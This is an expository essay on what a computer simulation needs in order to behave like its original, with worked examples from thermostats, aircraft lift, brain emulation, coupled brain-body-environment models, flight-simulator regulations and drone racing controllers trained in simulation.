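# Simulated surroundings, simulated flight and machine minds: what a simulation needs in order to behave like its original, and whether it is then the real thing

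## The three questions and the terms needed to ask them

A computer simulation steps through a series of numerical states, each of which stands for a state of something else, such as an aircraft wing, a storm or a patch of brain tissue. Engineers and weather forecasters have relied on the method for decades. Neuroscientists apply it to nervous systems, and some hope eventually to simulate a whole human brain. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a simulation would behave like the brain it copied and whether it would have a mind. They often end up discussing flight when they argue about these questions.

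A bird simulated in enough physical detail will fly as it should, provided that it has a simulated environment to fly in. Without simulated air, even a perfect copy of a swallow's muscles and feathers would beat its wings and get nowhere. The example is of interest mainly because it suggests that a faithful enough simulation of a brain might think. But that conclusion depends on the answers to three questions.

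1. Does the simulation behave as its original does? The simulated swallow should bank, stall and land when a real one would.
2. Is simulated flight flight? Something in the computer corresponds to a bird gaining height, but nothing in the room has left the ground.
3. Would a simulated mind be a mind?

A simulation can behave like its original without being the real thing. A weather model can correctly predict, to the hour, when heavy rain will fall on a city, but no rain falls in the computing centre. A machine can also really do what an animal does without being a good simulation of that animal. An airliner really flies, but it would be a poor simulation of a swallow because it cannot flap or perch.

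Showing that simulated flight is not real flight does not by itself show that a simulated mind is not a real mind. The philosopher Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, comes close to treating the two questions as one. He says that a computer can simulate the operations of a brain in the same sense in which it can simulate weather systems, the New York stock market or the pattern of airline flights over Latin America, and he denies that a program could amount to a mind. His opponents can grant that simulated storms make nobody wet and simulated fires burn nothing down, and still hold that minds are different, because having a mind is a matter of how the parts of a thing act on one another, and a simulation might reproduce that.

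### Simulation and instantiation

A household thermostat can illustrate the terms. The mercury in its thermometer falls as the room cools, and when it drops to a set height, a switch closes and the furnace lights. A short program can simulate this by taking a number that stands for the temperature, comparing it with another number, and outputting 1 for "furnace on" or 0 for "furnace off".

A **simulation** is a computation whose makers intend its states to correspond, step by step, to the states of some other system. If the states don't correspond, it is still a simulation, but a bad one. **Instantiation** means being a real case of something. A thermostat connected to a furnace is a real case of temperature control, but a thermostat program running by itself on a laptop is not, because it doesn't warm a room.

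Now suppose that an engineer replaces the switch in the real thermostat with a small computer that runs the same comparison, and wires it to the old thermometer and furnace. The room heats up exactly as before, and the program is now a working part of a real heating system. She cannot replace the thermometer with a program, because nothing would register the room's temperature, or the furnace, because the room would stay cold. A computer can really compare two numbers, but it cannot give off the required amount of heat on demand. The same program can therefore be a mere simulation on the laptop and a component of the real thing on the wall, depending on what it is connected to.

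Many writers say "implementation" where they could say "instantiation". This can be confusing, because programmers also say that a computer implements a program when it runs one. The laptop implements the thermostat program in this sense, but it heats nothing. As a physical machine, it does instantiate a particular pattern of electrical switching. The dispute about machine minds is over what else a computer might instantiate by switching in the right pattern.

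### System, surroundings and behaviour

The **system** is the part of the world we choose to study or copy. Its **surroundings** are everything outside it that acts on it or that it acts on. The **boundary** is the line between the two, and we describe it by listing the signals or forces that cross it. If the system is a thermostat alone, the furnace and the room are surroundings, heat crosses the boundary inward, and an electrical signal crosses outward. If the system is the thermostat and furnace together, the signal is internal, fuel and room temperature come in, and heat goes out. Either choice is legitimate, but whoever builds a simulation has to make one, because the model must include everything inside the boundary and something must supply the inputs that cross it.

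**Behaviour** is what a system does over time, including what it would do if its inputs were different. Matching a record of what a system did therefore achieves much less than matching its behaviour. A tape of Tuesday's signals to the furnace reproduces exactly what the thermostat did on Tuesday, but it would still light the furnace at six in the morning during a heatwave. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical language model trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and may be convincing on any subject the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas a faithful copy of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it could not. The diary contains far too little information to determine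 the state of the writer's brain.

A mathematical version of these ideas appears in the document from which most later work on brain simulation starts. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a system by its state x at time t, its input I and its output O. One rule gives the next state and another gives the output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

For the thermostat, I is the temperature, x is the position of the switch, and O is the signal to the furnace. A second system, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same series of inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom call it an emulation if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once the two sets of states are matched one to one, so that its states change in the same way as the original's.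 Simulation in the step-by-step sense is therefore closer to what they call emulation than to what they call simulation, which requires only matching outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues keep the same distinction, but "simulating a brain" may mean something different to another author.

The strict definition is too strict for brains. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until two runs have nothing in common, so no imperfect copy can track the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic, and they think it very plausible that brains contain chaos too. They also point out that people can think despite the noise in their brains. They therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done. This seems a reasonable standard for weather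 and swallows as well. A simulated swallow could meet it even if it turned left when the real one, in the same gusty air, turned right.

The definition requires the same inputs (I in the formula) for both systems, but it does not specify where those inputs come from. For a swallow, they include the air pressure on its feathers, which depends on what its wings did a moment earlier.

### Programs and minds

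Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, whatever material fills that role. A pain, for example, is roughly the state that injury causes and that causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that different materials can fill the same role. The usual comparison is with devices such as carburettors, which manufacturers can make of brass or steel. Searle accepts the comparison up to a point, but notes that we define carburettors and thermostats by the physical effects they produce, so only materials that can produce those effects will do.

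Computationalism goes further and holds that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. Searle calls this claim "Strong AI" and rejects it, but he accepts "Weak AI", the claim that a computer can simulate mental processes. People often treat functionalism and computationalism as the same view, but the thermostat shows that they differ. A thermostat is a clear case of a thing defined by its causal role, but no program is a thermostat until somebody connects it to a thermometer and a furnace. A functionalist could say the same of minds if the causal roles that matter involve the body or things outside it. If those roles hold only between states inside the head, computationalism becomes much more attractive.

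The Turing test is a proposal to settle such matters by behaviour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that if the question "Can machines think?" depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could answer it, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator, alone in a room, exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a later collection, describes the players more simply as a computer, a human interrogator and a human "foil". The typed messages set the boundary of what is tested. Turing wanted to keep tones of voice from giving anything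 away, but typing also excludes faces, hands and everything else that a body does. A machine might pass the test and be unable to pick up a cup. That is no defect in the test if nothing could keep up a conversation without most of a person's other abilities, but this is a substantial assumption.

Searle's Chinese room is an argument that no such test could be enough. In it, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a rulebook. Chinese speakers outside send in written questions. He follows the rules for matching their characters with other characters and sends out the results, which the speakers read as sensible answers. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle's general point is that a program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape (syntax), that minds have states which are about something (semantics),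 and that syntax does not guarantee semantics. The most common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle assumes from the outset that the answers are perfect, so his argument cannot show that a simulated brain would behave differently from a real one, and he does not claim that it does.

### Where a brain ends

Whole brain emulation raises all these issues at once. Sandberg and Bostrom describe it as scanning a particular brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on a computer, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. They think it should be enough to know the brain's parts, how they connect, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, without understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought.

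Sandberg and Bostrom set separate criteria of success for behaviour and for mind. An "individual brain emulation" succeeds if its activity and responses are more like those of the original brain than those of any other brain, and if it keeps most of the original's memories and skills. A "mind emulation" must also have subjective experiences of the same kind, which presupposes that experience can occur in more than one kind of material. Sandberg and Bostrom list this level for completeness but do not pursue it. The project could therefore meet all their behavioural targets without contradicting Searle's view.

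Even the behavioural targets require a decision about where to draw the simulation's boundary. A brain receives signals from the eyes, skin and muscles, responds to hormones and blood sugar, and sends out commands that move a body through a world. A simulated brain therefore needs a source for these inputs and something for its commands to control. Sandberg and Bostrom sketch a design with a brain emulator at the centre, a body simulator that turns its motor signals into movement and returns sensations, and an environment simulator in which the body moves. A robot could replace the simulated body and world. They explicitly assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body, and call this assumption "brain-centeredness".

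The spinal cord shows why it is hard to decide which parts of the nervous system to include in an emulation. There is evidence that neurons in the cord learn and that its networks for standing and stepping are flexible, although it is traditionally regarded as a cable with a few reflexes attached. Scanning only the brain would therefore lose any bodily skill the cord had acquired. Sandberg and Bostrom consider attaching a generic cord and letting it adapt, but they estimate that this might take months of the emulation's own time, with the simulated body more or less paralysed in the meantime. Including the original cord would be easier and add almost no work, since it has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the number in the brain.

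Scanning an extra piece of tissue would not capture body chemistry. Nutrients, hormones, salt levels, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals all affect the brain, mostly without our noticing. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of compounds in the body's metabolism at around 2,000 to 2,500 and expect most of them to change no faster than from second to second, so they infer that a chemical model would be fairly simple compared with the model of the brain. This is a plausible argument about how much computation the model would need, but it doesn't establish which compounds matter, or how much. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved whether an emulation must include the entire body, or whether researchers can isolate the brain or even a single region such as the cortex. They regard this as a question for experiment.

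## Why behaviour depends on surroundings, with an aircraft as the worked example

The formula that Sandberg and Bostrom use for a system has a place for the input but no rule that produces it. To show where the input comes from, we have to write the surroundings down as a second system and connect the two:

x' = f(x, u), y = g(x)

e' = h(e, y), u = k(e)

The first line is their formula again, with u for the input and y for the output. The prime means "rate of change", so f now gives how quickly the state x is changing, whereas their rule gave the next state. The second line describes the surroundings in the same way. The state of the surroundings is e, h is the rule for how e changes under the system's influence, and k picks out the part of e that acts back on the system.

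For example, the system could be a thermostat and its furnace, with the house as the surroundings. Here x is whether the furnace is lit, y is the heat it gives off, e is the temperature of the air and walls, and u is the temperature at the thermometer. The heat warms the room, which changes the thermometer reading.

A simulation of only the first line needs a source for the input u, unless the system runs without input. In that case, the rule reduces to x' = f(x), and the starting state determines all the system's later behaviour.

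If the system does need input, the easiest source is a recording. Suppose an engineer logs the temperature at the thermometer all through Tuesday and feeds the log to a simulated thermostat and furnace. If the system is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always produce the same change, and the simulation starts in the same state as the real system, then the simulation will repeat Tuesday exactly, without a model of the house. Both start in the same state and receive the same input, so they change in the same way and are in the same state at the next instant, and so on until midnight.

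Suppose she turns the simulated dial up by three degrees. In a real house the furnace would burn for longer, the room would warm up and the switch would open again. But the logged temperatures never go above Tuesday's, so the simulated furnace may burn all day. Once it gives off heat that the real furnace did not, the log no longer matches the simulated room. To get the right answer she must close the loop by computing the room's temperature from the heat that the simulated furnace produces.

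A recorded input doesn't go wrong in this way if it never depended on the output. The furnace doesn't affect the weather outdoors, so Tuesday's outdoor temperatures are good data for testing any heating system in any house. Only the indoor temperatures have to be recomputed.

A simulation therefore needs simulated surroundings when the system's outputs affect its later inputs and we want to know what the system would do in circumstances other than the recorded ones. A recording is enough to repeat one history. A simulation meant to reproduce behaviour meets the second condition by definition, so whether it needs simulated surroundings depends on the first. Real surroundings would work as well as simulated ones, if the engineer wired her program to a furnace in an actual house. A huge library of recordings, one for each thing the system might do, would also work, but a program that selects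 the right recording from what the system has just done is itself a very large model of the surroundings.

### An aircraft and its air

The upward force on a wing is

lift = ½ρV²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, V is the aircraft's speed through it, S is the area of the wing, and C is the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and on the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Of these quantities, only S belongs to the aircraft alone. The density belongs to the air, the speed is a speed relative to the air, and C depends on the direction from which the air arrives. However detailed a model of the aircraft is, it doesn't contain the lift.

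An aircraft with a mass of 1,100 kg and a wing area of 16.2 m², roughly a four-seat light aeroplane, weighs about 10,790 newtons. At 50 m/s near sea level, where the air density is 1.225 kg/m³, ½ρV² is 1,531 newtons per square metre. Multiplying this by the wing area gives 24,806 newtons, so the aircraft flies level if C is 10,790 ÷ 24,806, or about 0.435.

At 5,500 m the density is about 0.697 kg/m³. At the same speed and angle, the wing produces 57% of the lift, about 6,140 newtons, and the aircraft begins to accelerate downward at 4.2 m/s². To stay level, it would have to fly at about 66 m/s or meet the air at a steeper angle that raised C to about 0.76. With no air, the lift is zero for every speed, angle and wing shape, and the aircraft falls freely.

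A programmer could deal with all of this by entering one number for the density before the simulation starts. But a real atmosphere also pushes back differently when the aircraft moves differently, so the surroundings are more than a setting.

Two simulations of the aircraft in level flight at sea level could handle the air differently. One computes the air's force on the wing from the aircraft's motion at each moment. The other replays the forces recorded on an earlier level flight, which amount to a steady 10,790 newtons upward. As long as nothing disturbs them, the two flights are indistinguishable. But the second simulation in effect has no air, because its recorded force does not respond to the aircraft's motion.

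Now give both aircraft a small downward speed of 1 m/s, and hold the forward speed and the pitch attitude (the angle of the nose to the horizon) fixed. Because the first aircraft is sinking, the air meets its wing from slightly further below. The change of angle is 1 ÷ 50, or 0.02 radians, which is just over one degree. For a wing whose lift coefficient rises by 5 for each radian, C goes up by 0.1. This adds about 2,480 newtons of lift, which slows the sinking at a rate of about 2.3 m/s². As the sink slows, the extra angle shrinks and so does the extra lift. If w is the sinking speed, m the mass and a the lift slope of 5 per radian, then

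m w' = −½ρVSa w

and the sinking speed dies away exponentially with a time constant of

τ = 2m ÷ (ρVSa) ≈ 0.44 seconds

The time constant τ is the time the sink speed takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. The total height lost is the starting sink speed multiplied by τ, or about 0.44 m.

In the other simulation, the recorded lift still balances the weight, so there is no net force and the aircraft keeps sinking at 1 m/s for as long as the program runs.

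| Time after the disturbance | Sinking speed, responsive air | Height lost, responsive air | Height lost, replayed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.32 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 s | 0.10 m/s | 0.40 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 0.01 m/s | 0.44 m | 2 m |
| 60 s | 0 | 0.44 m | 60 m |

This calculation leaves out several effects, including changes in pitch and speed and the moment the flow over a wing takes to settle when the angle changes. These omissions do not affect the comparison, because the replayed forces would not respond to those changes either. If the pilot raised the nose in both aircraft, the first would start to climb and the second would carry on as before.

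The steadying effect also depends on the air, so it isn't a property of the aircraft alone. The formula for τ has the air's density in the denominator, so at the same speed in the thinner air of 5,500 m, with the wing angled to carry the weight, the sink rate would take 0.78 seconds to decrease by the same proportion. As the density goes to zero, τ grows without limit, so in a vacuum the aircraft would have the same wing, tail and mass, but nothing would resist its sinking.

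### Brains and what they are connected to

In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, the computer scientist Randall Beer (1995) modelled an agent, whether animal or robot, and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems, each with its own state and rule of change. The agent's behaviour comes from the coupling, and he held the two systems "jointly responsible" for it. *The dynamics of perception and action* applies the same scheme to people braking a vehicle, balancing an object or bouncing a ball on a racquet.

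His most detailed example is a simulated agent that plays a catching game, described in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003). The agent slides left and right while objects fall towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its eye is a fan of seven rays, each giving a stronger signal the closer the object is. Its nervous system has fourteen model neurons. A genetic algorithm chose the strengths of the connections by repeatedly varying a set of candidates and keeping the ones that did best. Sixteen equations describe the whole system, fourteen for the neurons and two for the object's position relative to the agent. The best agent scored 97% on average over 10,000 falls from random positions.

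The agent tells the shapes apart by centring itself under the object and then scanning it from side to side. With seven rays, it would be difficult to do this from one place. If the object is a circle, the swings get smaller until the agent is underneath, and if it is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. What the rays detect therefore always depends on how the agent has just moved, as the air's force on a wing depends on how the aircraft has just moved.

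Beer also tested the agent with stationary objects at various distances. At 75 units it centred itself on a circle and avoided a diamond, as it should, but at 50 units it did the reverse. This hardly matters with falling objects, because the agent has already moved under a circle or away from a diamond by the time the object is that close. But a researcher who tested the nervous system only with stationary objects at close range would conclude that it was built to catch diamonds.

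In another test, Beer swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall, expecting to find out when the agent made its decision. The agent was committed at some moments and uncommitted at later ones, and its response settled only when the movement was nearly complete. A recording of what the rays picked up during one fall would reflect all the agent's swings in that fall. It would be useless for predicting what the agent would do after a swap, because the agent would then swing differently.

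Beer concludes that behaviour cannot properly be attributed to the brain, the body or the environment in isolation, and in a later talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, calls the whole brain-body-environment system the proper unit of analysis. This is hard to dispute for the catching agent, but as a general principle it is a recommendation about what to study, and the equations do not require it. They can describe two systems that are strongly coupled or two that barely affect each other, and only measurement will show which we have. Beer presents the agent as an exercise for the intuition, not as a serious model of perception, and concedes in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mere idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

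A direct comparison between running with no input, replay and a closed loop comes from Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013), in *The situated HKB model*. Their model brain is a standard equation, which Haken, Kelso and Bunz devised for a pair of coupled oscillators. It has a single variable φ, the amount by which one oscillator is ahead of the other in its cycle:

φ' = 1 + I − 5 sin φ − 2 sin 2φ

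Here, I is the sensory input. They put this brain into a simulated two-wheeled robot whose motor speeds depend on φ, and gave it the task of moving towards where a stimulus, such as light, is strongest. The robot's sensor measures how quickly the stimulus changes, so the input depends on how the robot moves.

With no input, φ settles smoothly at 0.11. With the loop closed, the same equation produces a corkscrew path if the sensor is weak, a fairly direct path at one intermediate sensitivity, and a spiral if the sensor is strong. The brain's equation alone is not enough to predict these paths, because they also depend on the wheels, the sensor and the shape of the stimulus.

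For the replay, they gave a second copy of the brain exactly the input that the robot's brain was receiving, with no power to influence it. If φ* is the second copy's variable, then near the resting point

φ*(t) = φ(t) + [φ*(0) − φ(0)] e^(−8.87t)

Without noise, the replayed brain and the original differ only by the gap they started with, which shrinks to 37% of its size in about 0.11 seconds. If they start in the same state, they never differ. The formula from Aguilera and colleagues therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that only a robot in a closed loop can display the pattern of brain activity that goes with its behaviour. When they added small random disturbances to each copy separately, the gap persisted, with a variance about six times that of the difference between the disturbances.

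The aircraft, by contrast, ended up 60 m too low after one small push. Only the air opposes an aircraft's sinking, whereas this brain returns towards its resting point by itself. So if a system is stable on its own, a copy fed recorded inputs can recover very well from a disturbance. But its behaviour is still wrong, because it returns to the history of a robot that nobody disturbed. If the real robot's brain is disturbed, the wheels turn differently, the robot ends up somewhere else, and its sensor reads something different.

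Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran (2016), in *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling*, made a similar comparison using a robot that switches its preference between two lights. Its brain consists of three oscillators whose connections change as they run. In the coupled robot they found additional patterns of activity that last for a while and then dissolve, which they did not find in the isolated brain. The passive copy received the same signal as the coupled robot, so if the equations are deterministic, any difference between the two must have begun with a difference in their states.

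### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, made the best-known argument that behaviour depends on surroundings. In *The Psychology of Thinking* he describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep little dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant, leaving an irregular path that is hard to describe. Simon attributes this complexity to the surface of the beach rather than to the ant. Another small creature with a home in the same place might well follow a very similar path. So might a machine about the ant's size with a few simple rules, such as to climb steep slopes at an angle and to go round whatever it cannot cross.

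In terms of the equations, Simon claims that f and g may be quite simple even when the record of behaviour is complicated, because h and k describe a whole beach. To copy the ant's behaviour, we would need both the rules and a beach. A recording of the ant's steps would reproduce its path on the original beach, but on any other beach the same steps would run it into pebbles.

Simon offers this as a hypothesis to be tested, and real ants do not entirely fit it. *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits* presents a model in which one region of the insect brain generates a constant side-to-side oscillation, and signals from another region adjust it to steer. Walking ants show a similar oscillation at all times. If the model is right, some of the winding would remain on a flat beach.

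He then makes the same claim about human beings, with two reservations. He restricts it to thinking, leaving out the glands and viscera, and he counts a person's memories as part of the environment to which the thinker adapts. The second reservation is a large one, because it makes the remaining system simple by moving the boundary between thinker and environment inside the skull. It doesn't help anyone simulate a particular person, since the simulation has to include the memories whether they count as part of the thinker or part of the environment.

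Simon did not think that dependence on surroundings counted against describing the mind as a processor of symbols. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, set out to rebut the claim that symbolic models cannot capture people's interactions with the world. Beer, however, thinks the dynamical approach raises doubts about whether we need notions such as representation and computation at all. Simon and Beer could agree completely about how a beach shapes an ant's path and still disagree about what happens inside the ant.

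### Where little or nothing outside is needed

The simplest exception is an input that never changes. Gravity acts on the aircraft from outside, but it is only about 0.2% weaker at 5,500 m than at sea level, and nothing the pilot does will alter it. A flight simulation can therefore represent the Earth's pull with a single number. The input itself must be constant, not just the surroundings. In the sinking example, the air was uniform, but the force it exerted kept changing because the aircraft's motion did.

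The behaviour of a perfectly isolated system would not depend on its surroundings. Few real systems are perfectly isolated for long, but many are isolated enough for a limited purpose, such as a well-sealed vacuum flask over a few minutes.

Some nervous systems are a more interesting exception, because they generate rhythms internally. Early in the twentieth century, the leading account of walking, from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, was a closed loop in which each movement produced sensations that set off the next reflex. Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Blue plaque review series*, describe how Thomas Graham Brown, working in Sherrington's laboratory, published evidence against this account in 1911. He cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from a cat's hind legs, and then cut through the spinal cord higher up. The leg muscles still contracted in the alternating rhythm of stepping,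 which hardly differed from the rhythm with the sensory nerves intact. Circuits in the spinal cord, which biologists now call central pattern generators, were producing this rhythm without feedback from the legs.

Most of Brown's colleagues ignored him for half a century. Opinion changed after 1961, when Donald Wilson removed all sensation from the wings of locusts. A steady wind on the head still made them beat their wings in a coordinated rhythm, though more slowly than normal. He had set out to prove the opposite. Wilson and a colleague later replaced the wind with random electrical stimulation of the nerve cord in headless locusts, and the rhythm still appeared. His laboratory also found that the wings had to send signals for the beat to reach its normal speed, but the signals did not have to arrive in time with the beat, so a fairly crude substitute for them would be enough to maintain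 that speed.

Rillich, Stevenson and Pflueger (2013), in *Flight and Walking in Locusts*, cut a section of the locust's nervous system off from the senses and bathed it in pilocarpine, a drug that sets off the rhythms of walking and flying. The isolated circuits produced recognisable versions of both rhythms, but they did not fully reproduce the animal's behaviour. In an intact locust one wingbeat takes about 50 milliseconds, but without sensory feedback it takes 80 or more. Walking slowed much more. An intact locust takes between 0.2 and 1.3 seconds per step, while the isolated circuits took about 6 seconds at the stronger dose and about 9 at the weaker. At the stronger dose, 70% of the preparations also produced both rhythms at the same time, whereas a living locust either walks or flies.

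Brown himself thought that the built-in rhythm might be enough for a cat walking on an even surface, but that a cat stalking prey over rough ground would need its reflexes to adjust each step. An even surface is nearly a constant input, while on rough ground the next sensation depends on where the cat has just put its foot.

Even a steady rhythm may depend on more than the nervous system. Zapotocky, Bartussek and Fry (2013), in *Non linear dynamics of mechanosensory flight control in flies*, explain that a fly's wingbeat comes from power muscles that contract when stretched, and that nerve signals do not directly control its timing. *Proprioceptive feedback determines visuomotor gain in Drosophila* describes this arrangement as a mechanical oscillator in the thorax that takes the place of a central pattern generator. A faithful simulation of a locust's nervous system could therefore produce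 a wingbeat rhythm without a body, if something started it, but a simulation of a fly's nervous system would need at least a simulated thorax as well.

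## How much of the surroundings has to be modelled

A simulated fly needs a thorax to beat its wings, but it doesn't need a moon. The surroundings affect a system only through the input u, so the system will behave the same in any two sets of surroundings that return the same input for the same output. In the thermostat example, the model of the house can leave out the wallpaper and the individual bricks, but it must include how much heat the walls store, because this slows the warming of the room.

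The match has to hold for every output the system might produce in the circumstances of interest, and how close it has to be depends on the purpose. Treating a house as a single mass of warm air is probably enough to predict a month's fuel bill, but predicting how often the furnace switches on may require modelling the draught that blows past the thermometer.

Errors in the modelled surroundings also go round the feedback loop. Suppose the simulated air in the aircraft example supplies 1% too little lift. The aircraft begins to sink, which increases the lift until the sinking speed settles at about 0.04 m/s, and the aircraft loses 2.6 m of height in a minute. With the same error in a replayed force, nothing would oppose the sinking, and the aircraft would be about 177 m too low after a minute. Responsive surroundings can therefore be slightly wrong and still give a good answer, provided that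 the whole loop is stable. In an unstable system, such as a pencil balanced on its point, even a tiny error would soon determine which way the pencil fell.

### Models that hold under stated conditions

Zeigler (2026), in *Experimental Frame–System Under Test (EFSUT)*, defines an "experimental frame" as a specification of the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments on it. The frame puts the modeller's purpose into practical terms, and so determines what the model has to get right. If we want to know how lightning starts a forest fire, the frame might contain only lightning, rain, wind and smoke. A more refined frame would add the moisture in the vegetation and the amount of unburned material, but the model could still leave out animals such as owls.

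Zeigler's main example is an experiment in which predatory mites and the mites they ate lived on a few oranges scattered among rubber balls. The most detailed frame records the amount of food and the numbers of predators and prey at every position. Coarser frames record only totals, or only which kinds of mite are present. We can derive the coarse data from the detailed data by selecting, adding or categorising, but we can't recover the detailed data from the coarse. Zeigler therefore recommends starting with the question and choosing the simplest model that can answer it. A model of total numbers may be enough to find out whether the prey die out, but it won't help us decide where to put a barrier.

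A model that works well under one set of conditions can fail under another. Ohm's law describes an ordinary resistor very accurately, but not at high voltages, temperatures or signal frequencies. *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice* warns that designers often overlook this, and credits Zeigler with the remedy of writing down the conditions under which a model is valid. The conditions can also change after the model is finished. Zeigler's simulated orchard has to be compared repeatedly with the real one, because the real orchard's dynamics shift from season to season.

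This is harder to apply to an animal or a person than to a resistor, because we don't fully control what they will do next. A simulated swallow might glide correctly in uniform air, but it needs insects when it looks for food. A simulated person could decide to take up chemistry, and would then need substances to experiment on. If a simulation is supposed to reproduce everything a person might do, its frame has to include everything that person might act on.

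### What a flight simulator includes

Pilots train in simulators, so regulators have had to decide how much of the air a simulator must model. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides this. Its rules, contained in *14CFR60 Searchable Version*, grade full flight simulators from level A up to level D.

At every level, the simulated aircraft must respond correctly to changes in altitude, temperature, weight and thrust, among other things. From level B upward, the simulator must also model how a wing's lift and drag change close to the ground. Levels C and D require models of icing for aircraft that may fly in icing conditions, and these must include the loss of lift and the smaller angle at which an iced wing stalls. For many aircraft, levels C and D also require windshear, a sudden change in the wind, at four stages of take-off and landing. At least two further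 windshear models must have winds that vary independently in several directions at once. The simulator must model six runway conditions, including "wet on rubber residue".

The rules require a flight simulator to model the wind that strikes the aircraft, but not the weather system that produces it. Inside the cockpit, every instrument must work like the real one, but the windows don't have to open and the fire axe can be just a silhouette.

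To check all this, the operator runs the simulator through set manoeuvres and compares the results, mostly with records from flight tests of the real aircraft. The permitted differences include the following.

| What the test measures | Largest permitted difference |
|---|---|
| Response to a change of engine power on approach | 3 knots of airspeed, 100 feet of altitude, and 1.5° or 20% of pitch angle |
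| Stopping distance on a wet runway | 200 feet or 10% |
| Speed at which the stall warning starts | 3 knots |
| Delay in motion and instruments, levels C and D | 100 milliseconds |
| Delay in the view outside, levels C and D | 120 milliseconds |

In the power test, nobody corrects the aircraft's path during the recording, which runs from at least five seconds before the power changes until fifteen seconds after the change is complete. Whatever the aircraft does in that time comes from the aircraft and the air acting on each other, so a simulator that replayed the forces from steady flight would have no response to compare with the real aircraft's.

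Beyond the angle at which the wing stalls, the FAA sets no numerical tolerances for the simulated aircraft's motion and requires only the correct trend through to recovery. Flight tests in this region can be dangerous, so where flight data are limited, the FAA allows manufacturers to check the simulator against data from an engineering simulator, which is itself a simulation.

### Controllers that have to leave the simulation

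An experienced pilot can allow for a simulator's faults because she has flown real aircraft. A controller that has only run in simulation lacks that experience and may come to depend on the faults. This problem is familiar in evolutionary robotics, where researchers breed robot controllers by repeated variation and selection, as Beer did with his catching agent. A controller bred on a simulated floor that is always smooth may fall over on a carpet.

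Nick Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed "minimal simulations" for evolving robot controllers. The programmer chooses the few features of the world that the robot's behaviour should rely on and models those accurately. Everything else varies at random from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on any of the random features will do badly in some trials, so selection will remove it, and the controllers that remain should work in reality.

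Unlike most simulations, the method isn't meant to predict what an arbitrary controller would do in the real world, and it would give bad predictions for one that made clever use of a randomised feature. It also relies on the programmer to know in advance which features matter. It is therefore a good way to produce a working robot but a poor way to copy an existing animal, because evolution may have adapted the animal to the features the programmer chose to randomise.

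Drone racing has become a good test of how well a controller can move from simulated to real flight. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a system named Swift almost entirely in simulation. Swift learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program adjusts itself to earn more reward. It was rewarded for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. Swift then raced a real drone against three human champions, winning 15 of 25 races and setting the fastest time by half a second.

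Controllers trained only in simulation had flown poorly on real hardware. Kaufmann and colleagues traced this mainly to the simulated drone not moving quite like the real one and to noise in the real drone's estimate of its own position. They flew the real drone round the track while external motion-capture cameras recorded its actual position. The errors in its motion were largely repeatable, while those in its perception were largely random. They added a model of each to the simulation and trained the controller further. These corrections applied to one drone with one set of sensors on one track, and a marked change in lighting could still make the system fail.

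The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 made the transfer harder by limiting each drone to one forward-looking camera and its motion sensors, and by banning external tracking and precise measurement of the track. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, a drone from Delft University of Technology that reached about 100 km/h and beat three human champions in a knockout contest. Its best time for two laps was about 16.6 seconds. The paper gives no finishing time for either drone in the final.

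The Delft team relied on randomisation, much as Jakobi had recommended. During training, they varied the simulated drone's properties, such as its drag and motor response, mostly by up to 40 or 50%. In the fastest lap, the forces on the real drone differed from those in the standard model, at times by more than 30%, but the drone kept flying. The controller itself needed no further training on real flights.

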